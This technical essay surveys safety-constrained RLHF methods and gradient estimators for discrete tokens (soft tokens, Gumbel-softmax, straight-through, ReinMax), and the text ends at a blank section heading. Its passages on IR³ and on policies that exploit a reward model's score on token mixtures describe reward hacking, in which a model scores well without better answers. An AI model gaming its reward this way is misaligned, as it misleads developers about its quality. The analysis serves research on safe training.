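Human judges preferred CS-RLHF's responses to Safe RLHF's for harmlessness, with a win rate of 59.5% on 1,172 prompts. The two methods differ in both their cost model and their penalty, and the cost model may have mattered more. Safe RLHF's cost model marked only 94 of 1,000 Safe RLHF responses as safe, but experts confirmed that at least 714 were. No choice of penalty can correct an error in the costs. However, Dai and colleagues had found that a safety classifier's raw scores worked much worse as costs than their cost model did, so the benefit of a classifier probably depends on its training data and on how the method scales its output.

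The term "hard constraint" can also refer to a limit on an average. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) identifies features of a reconstructed reward that a model exploits to score well without giving better answers, a problem known as reward hacking. One of its remedies suppresses these features under a "hard constraint", but the formula uses an adaptive multiplier to limit their expected contribution to the reward, typically to 10–20% of its original level. The selected features can only add to the reward, so apart from a constant term, no response can offset another with a negative contribution. Still, a tenth of the responses could reach ten times the limit if the rest contributed nothing.

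HC-RLHF adds a statistical guarantee, again for the average. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, train under a pessimistic limit,

average cost + K · standard deviation of cost ≤ limit,

where K depends on the desired confidence and the sample sizes. They then score the trained model on held-out prompts and calculate an upper confidence bound on its average cost. If the bound is too high, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

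In the ten-response example, the 90% upper bound on the average cost is about 1.1, so the model fails the test. With 4,000 responses in the same proportions, the bound falls to about −0.05, and the model passes with a violation rate of 10%. More data gives a more precise estimate of the average, which is the wrong quantity to test. The standard-deviation term does help during training, because it adds pressure on outliers. In the example, K = 0.5 gives the severe response three times the slope of each safe one.

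In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B and a permitted failure rate of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model whose true average cost exceeded the limit. This fits the guarantee, though 30 trials without a failure can only rule out failure rates above about 10%. In another test, with Llama3.2-3B and average-cost limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, HC-RLHF met all five limits and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, but each result comes from a single run.

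### Limits on the tail and on the violation rate

RAD compares the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, sort the costs of each model's responses and compare them at matching quantiles, so that the worst tenth of one faces the worst tenth of the other. With Q₀(q) for the reference model's cost at quantile q and Q(q) for the trained model's, the rule is

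average over q of max(Q₀(q) − Q(q), 0) ≥ κ.

The comparison involves a sort, which they smooth with Sinkhorn iterations, related to the scaling step in NeuralNDCG.

This rule adds up the improvements and ignores the quantiles that got worse. Suppose the reference model gives the ten responses in the example, and a new model gives nine at −13 and one at +20. Nine responses improve by 12 each, which averages 10.8 over all ten and meets the limit of κ = 10 from the experiments. But when the response that got worse is included, the average cost improves by only 9.6, so the new model would fail a rule requiring the average cost to improve by 10. In general, any model that passes that averaged rule also passes RAD's unweighted rule, so RAD's is looser. The paper's guarantee holds only if no quantile gets worse, which the paper expects to be nearly true by the end of training.

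Weighting the quantiles addresses this. One option, conditional value at risk (CVaR), includes only the worst costs, up to a chosen fraction of the distribution, so making safe responses safer no longer counts. The results for Qwen2.5-3B fit this analysis. The cost model classified 93% of responses as safe for Safe RLHF, 92% for unweighted RAD, and 97% for RAD with CVaR weights. Focusing on a single quantile gave 88%, with a standard deviation of 10 points between runs. On HarmBench, which contains adversarial prompts outside the training data, GPT-4o-mini rated the CVaR model less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28.6% of prompts and more harmful on 24.9%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

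A chance constraint limits the violation rate itself. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, use one to prevent a model from losing its safety training when developers fine-tune it on something else. They start with a fixed set of safe responses and measure how much fine-tuning lowers each one's log-probability. A drop of more than 0.1 nats is a violation, and at most 5% of the responses may have one. If z is the amount by which the drop exceeds 0.1, they replace the violation count with the average of

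max(1 + 10z, 0).

This function never falls below the count it replaces, like the convex losses that lie above the 0-1 loss. If its average is at most 0.05, the original rule must therefore hold. A plain sigmoid doesn't guarantee this, because it counts only half a violation at the threshold.

The guarantee requires a much stricter rule. A violation with z = 8 contributes 81, so the constraint allows about one such violation in 1,600 responses instead of one in 20. A slope steeper than 10 would bring the function closer to the count for safe responses but further from it for violations. The gradient passes through the cost here because the responses are fixed. The function also keeps a constant slope on severe violations, as the hinge does. At each step, the algorithm keeps the ordinary fine-tuning update if it satisfies the constraint. Otherwise, it adds the smallest correction needed to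 satisfy it, based on estimates from a small batch.

They tested the method on 1,000 fine-tuning examples, half of them harmful. The table gives the share of responses to 700 held-out harmful prompts that a classifier flagged, after fine-tuning on a sentiment task:

| | Before fine-tuning | Unprotected fine-tuning | Chance constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 35% | 55% | 34% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 55% | 67% | 54% |
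| Llama-3.1-8B | 79% | 91% | 78% |

The constraint preserved the model's original level of safety, as its definition requires. But the 5% limit applies to the probabilities of fixed safe responses, not to what the model writes, so it doesn't mean that only 5% of the model's responses are harmful. It also only prevents deterioration from a starting point that was often harmful already. Entesari and Fazlyab list the fixed dataset as a limitation and suggest applying the constraint to scores of the model's own responses. The constraint can also reduce accuracy on the training task. On grade-school mathematics, the smaller Qwen model reached 27% accuracy with it and 63% without it. The main comparison covers seven other defences but has no run that limits the average drop with the same algorithm, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the chance constraint.

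Other methods control risk when the model responds, without changing its weights. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) limits the share of accepted responses that contain fabrications, using a sequential test that can also flag a prompt as infeasible. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) tracks a running safety state during generation and aims for safe responses with probability approaching one. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) still uses the averaged rule. It starts from Safe RLHF's constraint and moves the trade-off between reward and cost to decoding.

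### The case for averages

An average cost is easy to train on because it adds one term to the reward, every response contributes to the estimate, and severe violations count for more than trivial ones. Averaged rules also have better theoretical support. Wachi and colleagues prove upper bounds on how far SACPO's policy can fall short of the best policy and how far it can exceed the safety limit. For constrained reinforcement learning in general, Peng and colleagues cite an earlier proof of strong duality, which means that the penalized problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one. They expect strong duality to fail for the strict per-response rule, because the usual proof needs a policy that does better than the limit requires, and no policy can have a violation rate below zero.

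A limit of 1% does leave room, and the same kind of duality applies to the violation rate because it is the average of a cost that is either 0 or 1. Policy gradients can train on this cost without smoothing, but the signal is noisy. If 1% of responses are violations, about half the batches of 64 contain none, and those batches carry no information about how to avoid violations. Raw costs are more informative because they distinguish a response just below the threshold from one far below it. Averaging the raw cost of sampled responses therefore makes the signal steadier but less accurate.

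Developers can also tighten an averaged rule by lowering its limit. Dai and colleagues lowered theirs from 0 to −3 after the first round. The ten-response model would fail the new limit, but it would pass if the costs of its nine safe responses fell from −1 to about −4.3, even though one response in ten would still be a violation. A lower limit guarantees a maximum violation rate only if costs have a floor. If no cost is below −B and the average is at most −d, Markov's inequality limits the violation rate to 1 − d/B. With a floor of −5 and a limit of −3, that allows a rate of up to 40%. If developers raise every cost below −1 to −1 and require an average of at most −0.9, the rate can't exceed 10%.

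## Feeding a reward model mixtures of tokens

A policy gradient uses only the score that a reward model gives to a finished response. But a reward model is a neural network, so developers can also compute its gradient, which is how the score would change if each part of the input changed slightly. This gradient contains far more information than a single score. To use it, developers have to replace each token, which is discrete, with something that can vary continuously.

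### One-hot vectors and soft tokens

Software can represent a token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in the token's position and 0 everywhere else. A language model first turns this vector into an embedding, a list of numbers learned for that token. Multiplying the one-hot vector for token k by the table of embeddings gives the token's embedding, E_k.

The same multiplication works with any set of weights that sum to one. A soft token uses such weights in place of the one-hot vector, such as 0.8 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no", and the model receives 0.8 · E_yes + 0.2 · E_no. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026), which studies how language models reason with such inputs, calls this "forced superposition". The simplest weights are the policy's own probabilities p_k, which give the expected embedding

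ē = Σ p_k · E_k.

The relaxation would be exact if the reward were a linear function of the embedding, because the score of ē would then equal the average reward of sampled tokens. But reward models are deep networks and aren't linear.

### Adding Gumbel noise

Unlike the expected embedding, which involves no sampling, Gumbel-softmax keeps the randomness and relaxes only the choice of a single token. It builds on the Gumbel-max trick, which samples a token by adding noise to the log probabilities. For each token k, the trick draws u_k uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes g_k = −log(−log u_k). It then chooses the token with the largest log p_k + g_k, which selects token k with probability exactly p_k.

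Huijben and colleagues explain why with the example of people arriving at a poster session. If students arrive at random at a rate of eight an hour and professors at two an hour, the first person to arrive is a student 80% of the time. Tokens can be treated as arrivals in the same way, with token k arriving at rate p_k. Its arrival time is −log(u_k)/p_k, and it arrives first with probability p_k. The negative logarithm of that time is log p_k + g_k, so the first token to arrive is the one with the largest log p_k + g_k.

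The noise doesn't depend on the policy, so the only obstacle left is picking the maximum. Jang and colleagues replace that step with a softmax at temperature τ:

y_k = exp((log p_k + g_k)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log p_j + g_j)/τ).

The reward model then receives Σ y_k · E_k. Suppose "yes" has probability 0.8 and "no" has probability 0.2, and the noise is 0.1 for "yes" and 1.2 for "no". Adding the noise to the log-probabilities gives −0.12 for "yes" and −0.41 for "no", so the Gumbel-max trick picks "yes". Gumbel-softmax gives "yes" a weight of 0.57 at τ = 1 and 0.95 at τ = 0.1.

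For this policy, the expected embedding is always 80% "yes". At low τ, Gumbel-softmax is nearly all "yes" in about 80% of draws and nearly all "no" in most of the rest, so the reward model usually gets something close to a real token. Low τ also makes the gradient noisier. At higher τ, the draws are smoother, but their average moves toward equal weights. At τ = 1, the average weight on "yes" is 0.72.

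### The gradient from the reward to the policy

Let z_k be the policy's logit for token k, the number that a softmax turns into the probability p_k. Software first backpropagates through the reward model to get v, the gradient of the score with respect to the mixture. For the expected embedding, the chain rule then gives

∂R/∂z_k = p_k · v · (E_k − ē),

and ordinary backpropagation carries this into the policy's parameters. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft-Di[M]O*, which applies expected embeddings to image generators, give the same gradient in matrix form.

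The gradient of the true average reward is p_k · (R_k − R̄), where R_k is the reward for token k and R̄ is the average over tokens. The relaxation replaces each token's actual advantage, R_k − R̄, with a linear estimate made from the mixture. One backward pass produces an estimate for every token in the vocabulary, while a policy gradient needs a separate sample to test each token. But the estimate may be poor for tokens whose embeddings are far from the mixture.

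The weights come from the policy and the embeddings from the reward model, so the two models need the same vocabulary. With ordinary text, a developer can decode one model's tokens and re-encode the text for the other, but a mixture of tokens can't be decoded into text. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* partly solves this by giving tokens missing from the reward model's vocabulary an embedding of zero. Rewards still improved when the paper used this method with LLaDA-8B, whose vocabulary overlaps by only 45% with one reward model's and 55% with another's. However, the formula still changes the missing tokens' logits when E_k = 0, and a policy that gives those tokens high probability produces a mixture shrunk toward zero, which is unlike any text the reward model was trained on.

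### A mixture that outscores both tokens

In the earlier yes-or-no example, one surrogate peaked at a blend that outscored both real tokens. With a slightly different function, the result also depends on where training starts. The real tokens again earn 0 and 1, and the reward model scores both correctly, but a mixture with share x of the better token gets the invented score

f(x) = −x + 6x² − 4x³.

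With the expected embedding, x is the policy's probability p of choosing the better token. As before, the average reward when sampling is p, with a slope of 1.

| Probability of the better token | Score of the mixture | Average reward when sampling | Slope of the mixture's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.04 | 0.05 | −0.43 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 0.91 | 1.04 | 0.91 | 0 |
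| 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.99 | −0.88 |

A policy that starts with probability 0.5 on the right token climbs to about 0.91 and stops. The surrogate is then 1.04, while the average reward from sampling is 0.91. If the policy starts at 0.99, training lowers its average sampled reward to 0.91 while raising the surrogate. If it starts below about 0.09, the surrogate's slope is negative, so training moves the policy to the wrong token.

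Better preference data for real tokens wouldn't necessarily help, since the reward model already scores them correctly. Always outputting the most probable token would hide the problem at 0.91, where that token earns the full reward of 1. If the policy had moved to the wrong token, doing this would earn 0.

Gumbel-softmax does much better with this function. At τ = 1, averaging the score over the noise moves the optimum from 0.91 to about 0.996. Below a temperature of about 0.71, a threshold specific to this function, the optimum is at p = 1, as it should be. The noise helps because it spreads the draws over many mixtures, so the policy can't hold the input at the highest-scoring one.

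### Why confident policies suffer less

Zhu and colleagues derive a limit on how far the score of the expected embedding can be from the true average reward:

|R(ē) − average of R(E_k)| ≤ ½ · L · average of ‖E_k − ē‖².

L is the largest curvature of the reward model, which bounds how quickly its slope can change. The average squared distance on the right is the embedding variance. The proof expands R around ē. The linear terms average to zero because ē is the mean of the embeddings, which leaves half the curvature times the squared distance. Zhu and colleagues state the bound with the variance in the direction where it is largest, but their proof supports only the total variance over all directions, which can be much larger.

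In the two-token example, the curvature is at most 12 and the variance is p(1 − p). The bound is 0.96 at p = 0.8, where the actual error is 0.19, and 0.06 at p = 0.99, where the error is 0.02. More generally, if the top token has probability 1 − ε and no embedding is longer than B, the variance is at most about 4B²ε, so the bound shrinks in proportion to the probability left for other tokens.

The bound limits the error in the score but not in its slope. At p = 0.99, the score is nearly right but its slope has the wrong sign. This is possible because the reward left to gain shrinks as fast as the error. When the policy puts probability 1 − ε on the better token, it can gain only ε more reward, while the mixture overstates the reward by about 2ε. The gradient on the logits contains a factor of p(1 − p), so a confident policy changes slowly, but if it changes, its variance grows and the bound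 loosens.

The bound is weaker for long responses because the variances of all positions add up when a generator samples its tokens independently, as Zhu and colleagues assume. Their image generators made very confident predictions, and pictures decoded from mixtures looked almost identical to those decoded from sampled tokens. They argue that text is more sensitive to small changes, because changing one word can make a sentence ungrammatical or nonsensical, while changing a few image tokens barely alters a picture.

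Language models can also be much less confident. Diffusion language models start from fully masked text and fill in tokens over many steps. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* describes entropies of about 4 to 6 nats per token early in this process, equivalent to an even choice among roughly 55 to 400 tokens.

### How language models process mixtures

Researchers have studied mixed embeddings mainly as a way for models to reason without committing to one word at a time. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, examined nearly a million reasoning steps by QwQ-32B on competition mathematics. At each step they compared the model's next-token predictions when it was given the full mixture, only the mixture's most probable token, or only its second most probable token. The predictions from the mixture were usually almost identical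 to those from the top token and often completely different from those from the second.

This is partly expected, since the top token often has most of the weight. Wu and colleagues therefore also built mixtures with a 60–40 split between tokens with different meanings, and decoded the model's intermediate layers. Both tokens influenced the first two or three layers. In later layers, the model's leading candidates increasingly matched those for the 60% token alone. In some cases, though, a mixture led the model to a continuation that the top token alone would not have produced.

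On average across eight benchmarks, reasoning with plain token mixtures was less accurate than ordinary sampling for all three models tested. Adding Gumbel noise at τ = 0.5 raised accuracy slightly above ordinary sampling. This fits the explanation that models follow the dominant token, because the noise changes which token dominates.

Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, measured the effect with 1,000 questions, such as whether a blend of two words like "lava" and "fridge" is hot or cold. The test tracks how far the model's internal state moves from one word's state to the other's as the blend changes. A score of 1 means the state moves in exact proportion to the blend, and 0 means it jumps at the halfway point. The smallest Qwen3.5 model scored 0.63 and the largest 0.13. Gemma 4 scores also fell with size, from 0.475 to 0.16. Untrained copies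 of the same networks scored between 0.57 and 0.82, so training accounts for much of the distortion.

In a more striking example, a blend of half "blood", a quarter "grass" and a quarter "sky" should arguably give the color red a probability of 50%. Across several such triples and rewordings of the question, the models gave the majority color a probability of 99.5%. But the final softmax alone could produce most of this effect. If each word on its own put its color 20 nats ahead of the others, averaging the logits exactly would still give red about 99%. A typical reward model turns its last internal state into a single number without a softmax over words, so the measurements of internal states are more relevant to it than the color test.

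Mixtures can also collapse while the policy is writing. A policy that produces one token at a time has to read what it has already written, and if that includes soft tokens, each mixture affects the next. Backour models the case of two competing tokens as

u_next = tanh(L · u / 2),

where u is the difference between their weights and L now measures how strongly the two tokens lead to different continuations. At L = 4, a 55–45 split becomes 97–3 after five steps. Below L = 2, every split moves toward 50–50, which also erases the original proportions. In tests with Qwen3.5-4B and a Gemma 4 model, L was mostly above 2.

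### If reward models also follow the dominant token

Many reward models are fine-tuned language models, so they may process mixtures in the same way. In the two-token example, the score would then be closer to a steep step at the halfway point, such as σ((x − 0.5)/0.05), than to f(x). No mixture beats the better token under this function, but training can stall. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the surrogate rises from 0.5 to 0.98, although three samples in ten are still wrong. The slope is only 0.05 instead of 1 at p = 0.8, and also at p = 0.2, where the policy still samples the wrong token 80% of the time.

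With Gumbel-softmax, each of the two tokens dominates the mixture as often as the policy would sample it, so the average score would be close to the true average reward. But most of the gradient would come from the few draws near an even split, which would make it very noisy.

Overshooting also remains possible. Backour's score measures movement along the line between two words' internal states, but a mixture's state can leave that line in a direction that raises the reward.

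### Evidence that policies exploit mixtures

There is hardly any direct evidence that trained policies exploit mixtures. Wu et al. and Backour studied ordinary language models, not reward models, and didn't train a policy against either kind of model. The closest test is in *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*, which adjusts a policy's logits during generation without changing its weights. The paper generated four responses per prompt with Dream 7B and recorded the highest reward. The temperatures in the table control the randomness of the text, not the relaxation.

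| Prompts and sampling temperature | No guidance | Expected embeddings | Sampled tokens, straight-through gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-Bench-2, 0.1 | 0.18 | 2.19 | 2.95 |
| Reward-Bench-2, 0.7 | 2.99 | 3.95 | 3.62 |
| JudgeBench, 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 1.67 |
| JudgeBench, 0.7 | 1.65 | 2.30 | 1.87 |
| RM-Bench, 0.1 | 3.05 | 3.33 | 4.72 |
| RM-Bench, 0.7 | 5.11 | 5.45 | 5.11 |

The rewards are for finished text made of real tokens, so gradients from mixtures were useful in all six settings. But in one setting, RM-Bench at temperature 0.1, guidance with expected embeddings lowered the average reward of the four responses from 3.02 to 2.59. Guidance with sampled tokens lowered it further, to 2.46, so mixtures can't fully explain the drop.

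The paper's own method, EntRGi, blends the expected embedding with a sampled token, giving the sampled token more weight where the policy is less certain. On two of the three benchmarks, making more than three or four gradient updates per generation step lowered the reward of the finished text. This drop fits relaxation error better than the reward hacking the paper warns of, because a policy that exploited only the reward model's errors on real text should have raised that model's score. Gradient updates that were too large could also have lowered the reward. The mixtures' own scores would help to distinguish relaxation error from overly large updates, but the comparison covers only finished text.

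## Straight-through estimators and the bias they keep

A reward model's score for a mixture of tokens can be far from its score for any real text. Straight-through estimators avoid this by scoring a real sampled token and using a smooth function only to compute the gradient. The measured reward is then correct for the sampled text, but the gradient can still be wrong, and for some reward functions it has the wrong sign.

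### A hard forward pass and a soft backward pass

In code, the method takes one line:

```
token = soft - stop_gradient(soft) + hard
```

Here `hard` is the one-hot vector of the sampled token and `soft` is the vector of probabilities. The function `stop_gradient` returns its input unchanged, but the software treats the result as a constant when computing derivatives. Suppose `soft` is (0.8, 0.2) and the sampler draws the first token. The forward pass gives 0.8 − 0.8 + 1 = 1 for the first entry and 0.2 − 0.2 + 0 = 0 for the second, so the reward model receives exactly (1, 0). In the backward pass only the first `soft` has a derivative, so the gradient reaches the policy as if the reward model had received the probabilities.

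Let D be the one-hot vector of the sampled token, v the gradient of the score with respect to that vector, and p the policy's probabilities. Let J(q) = diag(q) − qqᵀ, the matrix of a softmax's derivatives when its output is q. The main estimators of the gradient on the policy's logits are:

| Estimator | Formula |
|---|---|
| Plain straight-through | J(p) · v |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | J(y) · v / τ |
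| ReinMax | 2 · J((p + D)/2) · v − ½ · J(p) · v |

In the Gumbel-softmax version, D and the relaxed sample y are computed from the same noise. Jang and colleagues introduced this version for models that must output a discrete value. *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) proposed ReinMax. Each estimator needs only one forward and one backward pass through the reward model.

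### Rectangles and trapezoids

If R_k is the reward for token k, the true gradient on that token's logit is

p_k · Σ_j p_j · (R_k − R_j).

The exact gradient for token k depends on the differences R_k − R_j between its reward and that of every other token j. A single sample doesn't give these differences, but the backward pass gives the reward model's slope at the sampled token. Liu and colleagues prove that the plain straight-through estimator, on average, replaces each difference with the slope at j times the step from j to k. This first-order approximation is exact if the score is a linear function of the one-hot vector. ReinMax uses the average of the slopes at j and k, times the same step. This second-order approximation is also exact for quadratic functions.

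Wang and Bui (2026) give a geometric version in *Beyond ReinMax*. The difference R_k − R_j is the area under the slope curve along the straight line from token j to token k. The plain estimator approximates this area with a rectangle whose height is the slope at j, while ReinMax uses a trapezoid whose parallel sides are the slopes at j and k. Simpson's rule would be more accurate, but it needs the slope at the midpoint, so the reward model would again have to score a mixture.

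ReinMax sees only one sampled token at a time, so it gets the two-ended average by reweighting. With two tokens, let x be the better token's share, p its probability and f(x) the score. The ReinMax formula then reduces to the slope at the sampled token times half the probability of the other token. The average over draws is

p · ½(1 − p) · f′(1) + (1 − p) · ½p · f′(0) = p(1 − p) · ½[f′(0) + f′(1)].

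The true gradient is p(1 − p) · [f(1) − f(0)], so ReinMax is correct whenever the average of the slopes of f at 0 and 1 equals f(1) − f(0).

### A gradient with the wrong sign

The two-token function used earlier for mixtures, f(x) = −x + 6x² − 4x³, breaks this condition badly. Its slope, −1 + 12x − 12x², is −1 at both ends, although the reward rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. The score dips below 0 just after x = 0, rises above 1, and then falls back to 1 at x = 1.

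When the two tokens are equally likely, the true gradient on the better token's logit is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = +0.25. The plain straight-through estimator multiplies the same 0.25 by a slope of −1, whichever token is sampled, and gives −0.25. ReinMax averages two slopes of −1, so it also gives −0.25.

| Estimator at p = 0.5 | Average gradient | Standard deviation between draws |
|---|---|---|
| True gradient | +0.25 | |
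| Policy gradient, no baseline | +0.25 | 0.25 |
| Plain straight-through | −0.25 | 0 |
| ReinMax | −0.25 | 0 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax, τ = 1 | −0.17 | 0.07 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax, τ = 0.1 | −0.25 | 0.59 |
| Fully soft Gumbel-softmax, τ = 1 | +0.23 | 0.19 |
| Fully soft Gumbel-softmax, τ = 0.1 | +0.25 | 0.96 |

All the straight-through methods push the policy toward the worse token from any starting probability. The expected embedding did better on this function, reaching a probability of 0.91 from any start above about 0.09. Drawing more samples would not reveal the error, because the plain estimator produces the same wrong estimate every time. The measured reward would reveal it, because it is computed from real tokens and would fall from 0.5 toward 0 during training.

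The example is invented, but it shows a general weakness. The function g(x) = x gives both real tokens the same rewards as f, and the plain estimator and ReinMax are exactly right for g. Gourevitch, Durmus and colleagues (2026) point out in *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* that the true gradient depends only on the function's values at discrete points, while these estimators differentiate one particular continuous extension of the function. Preference training compares scores for real text, so it doesn't directly constrain the slopes that straight-through estimators use.

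No weighting of the slopes can solve this for every function. *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (He and Wu, 2026) proves this using a function that has a smooth bump at one discrete value and is zero at all the others. The slope is zero at every value the sampler can draw, including the top of the bump, so any weighted slope is also zero. But the average reward still changes with the probability of drawing the value at the bump.

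The plain estimator can fail on much simpler functions. Suppose training minimizes the loss (x − 0.49)² over a choice between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.2401 at x = 0 and 0.2601 at x = 1, so the best policy always chooses 0. If p is the probability of choosing 1, the plain estimator's average slope is 2(p − 0.49). This is zero at p = 0.49, so training settles on a policy that chooses 0 and 1 almost equally often. ReinMax is exact here because the function is quadratic. *What to Do When Your Discrete Optimization Is the Size of a Neural Network?* (2024) confirms in an experiment that a straight-through estimator fails on this kind of problem, and cites an earlier demonstration that Gumbel-softmax estimators also fail on it.

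A gradient estimate can point in the right direction but have the wrong size. For g(x) = x at p = 0.5, straight-through Gumbel-softmax with τ = 1 gives an average gradient of 0.17, while the true value is 0.25. A higher learning rate would compensate if the reward were the only term in the objective. But RLHF also has a KL penalty, and if the penalty's gradient is exact, shrinking the reward gradient by a third has the same effect as raising β by half. *Bias-Variance Tradeoffs in Single-Sample Binary Gradient Estimators* (Shekhovtsov, 2021) describes a similar error in an image model, where an earlier paper had combined an exact KL term with a straight-through gradient that was wrong by a factor of two.

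### The limit as the temperature falls

In the table, lowering τ appears to correct the fully soft Gumbel-softmax but not the straight-through version. To see why, let η be the better token's logit minus the other token's, and let z be the other token's noise minus the better token's, which follows a logistic distribution. Define s = (η − z)/τ. The relaxed sample gives the better token a weight of σ(s), and the hard sample is that token if s > 0. The derivative of the weight with respect to η is σ′(s)/τ.

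This derivative is large only when s is close to zero. At low τ, that requires z to fall in a narrow band around η, with a width proportional to τ. The density of the noise in that band is nearly constant at p(1 − p). The narrow band contributes a factor of τ, which cancels the 1/τ in the derivative. As τ falls to zero, the fully soft average therefore approaches

p(1 − p) · ∫ f′(σ(s)) · σ′(s) ds = p(1 − p) · [f(1) − f(0)],

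because substituting u = σ(s) turns the integral into the area under f′ from 0 to 1. The soft samples pass through every mixture between the two tokens, so they pick up the whole rise in reward. The straight-through version uses f′(0) whenever s is negative and f′(1) whenever it is positive. Each half of the band has the same weight, so the average approaches

p(1 − p) · ½[f′(0) + f′(1)].

This is the average of the ReinMax estimator. In *Generalized and Optimal Straight-Through Estimators*, Hooper and Shekhovtsov (2026) prove for the general case that ReinMax is identical to the zero-temperature limit of Gumbel-Rao. Gumbel-Rao has the same average as straight-through Gumbel-softmax but is less noisy.

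Straight-through Gumbel-softmax has low bias at low temperatures if the reward function is close to quadratic. Papers often make this claim without the condition. Paulus, Maddison and Krause (2020) do so in *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator*, and Wang and Bui repeat it. Shekhovtsov had already proved that the bias vanishes for quadratics, and that in general it approaches the bias of an older estimator, DARN, which also depends only on the end slopes. For the function f above, lowering the temperature worsens the bias from −0.42 at τ = 1 to −0.50 in the limit.

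In *Soft-Di[M]O*, Zhu and colleagues state that the bias remains as τ goes to zero unless the policy is certain of its choice. This is true for most reward functions, though not for quadratics. The reason is hard to see from their bound, whose main term is a constant C times the average distance between the hard and soft samples. That distance shrinks to zero with τ, but C depends on the size of the soft sample's derivative, which grows as 1/τ, so the term does not vanish as it would if C were fixed. For two equally likely tokens at low temperatures, the average distance is about 0.35τ and the derivative peaks at 0.25/τ, so their product stays at about 0.087 as τ falls.

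Zhu and colleagues also contrast this "first-order" bias with the "second-order" bias of expected embeddings. But the bound for expected embeddings covers only the score, while the straight-through bound covers the gradient, so the comparison doesn't show which method gives a better gradient.

Fully soft Gumbel-softmax has the right limit, but its variance grows as 1/τ. At very low temperatures, nearly all sampled gradients are close to zero and a rare few are enormous. Shekhovtsov was therefore surprised that BayesBiNN, a method for training networks with binary weights, worked well with Gumbel-softmax at τ = 10⁻¹⁰. It worked because the published code added 10⁻¹⁰ to the numerator and denominator of a scaling factor. This constant was large enough relative to τ to make the method effectively a deterministic straight-through estimator.

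### Measured bias and variance

Wang and Bui measured these errors on pictures of handwritten digits, using variational autoencoders (VAEs), networks that compress an image into a short code and then reconstruct it. Their smallest network had a code of four variables with eight options each, few enough to calculate the exact gradient. After 50 epochs of training, the standard deviation over 1,024 samples was 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for the plain estimator. ReinMax would need about seven times as many samples to get the same level of noise in its average.

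The extra noise comes from the term J((p + D)/2), which changes with the sampled token. Suppose one of two tokens has probability 0.99 and the slope is 1 everywhere. The plain estimator gives 0.0099 on every draw. ReinMax gives 0.005 on 99% of draws and 0.495 on the rest, so its average is the same. To check this explanation in the VAE, Wang and Bui replaced D in that term with the most probable option, which doesn't vary between draws. The standard deviation fell to 2.9, but the bias rose so much that the estimator no longer worked.

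They measured bias as the cosine similarity between the exact gradient and the average of 1,024 estimates. ReinMax's average was closest in direction to the exact gradient. But cosine similarity ignores length, so it would not detect scaling errors that change the effective KL penalty.

The table gives the loss on test images, where lower is better. ReinMax-Rao and ReinMax-CV are Wang and Bui's own estimators, which reduce ReinMax's variance in different ways.

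| Options × variables in the code | 8 × 4 | 64 × 8 | 10 × 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain straight-through | 137.0 | 115.5 | 136.5 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | 128.7 | 106.0 | 101.7 |
| Gumbel-Rao | 127.6 | 113.7 | 104.0 |
| ReinMax | 127.3 | 103.4 | 100.8 |
| ReinMax-Rao | 126.6 | 102.8 | 101.0 |
| ReinMax-CV | 126.6 | 103.0 | 100.5 |

The plain estimator was much less noisy than ReinMax in the smallest network, but it had the worst loss in every column, so its bias clearly matters here. The ReinMax methods differ from one another by less than one point. ReinMax-Rao did best where each variable had the most options, 64, and Wang and Bui suggest that low variance matters more in larger problems. That could be relevant to language models, though they choose among tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens.

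### Averaging out the noise

Gumbel-Rao reduces the variance of straight-through Gumbel-softmax by Rao-Blackwellization. Many noise values lead to the same sampled token, and the reward model's slope v depends only on the token. Paulus and colleagues therefore draw the token first, then draw several sets of noise that would have produced it, and average J(y)/τ over them.

The earlier picture of tokens arriving at random times shows how to draw such noise. The time t of the first arrival doesn't depend on which token arrives. Once token i has arrived, each other token j arrives after a further random wait at its usual rate p_j. The negative logarithms of these arrival times are the noisy log-probabilities that go into the softmax.

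Averaging over noise doesn't require another pass through the reward model, so it should add relatively little computation when the reward model is large. It made training about three times slower in Wang and Bui's small VAEs, where the rest of the computation was light. It helps most at low temperatures and with small batches, because a larger batch also averages out the same noise.

Gumbel-Rao has the same bias as the estimator it improves. For f at τ = 0.1 and p = 0.5, it would reduce the standard deviation from 0.59 to zero by returning −0.25 on every draw. The averages are only guaranteed to match for the formula, because Wang and Bui note that the public implementations leave out part of the derivative. They think this is why ReinMax-CV, which uses the same code, had more bias than ReinMax, when in theory the two should have equal bias.

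### Removing the bias

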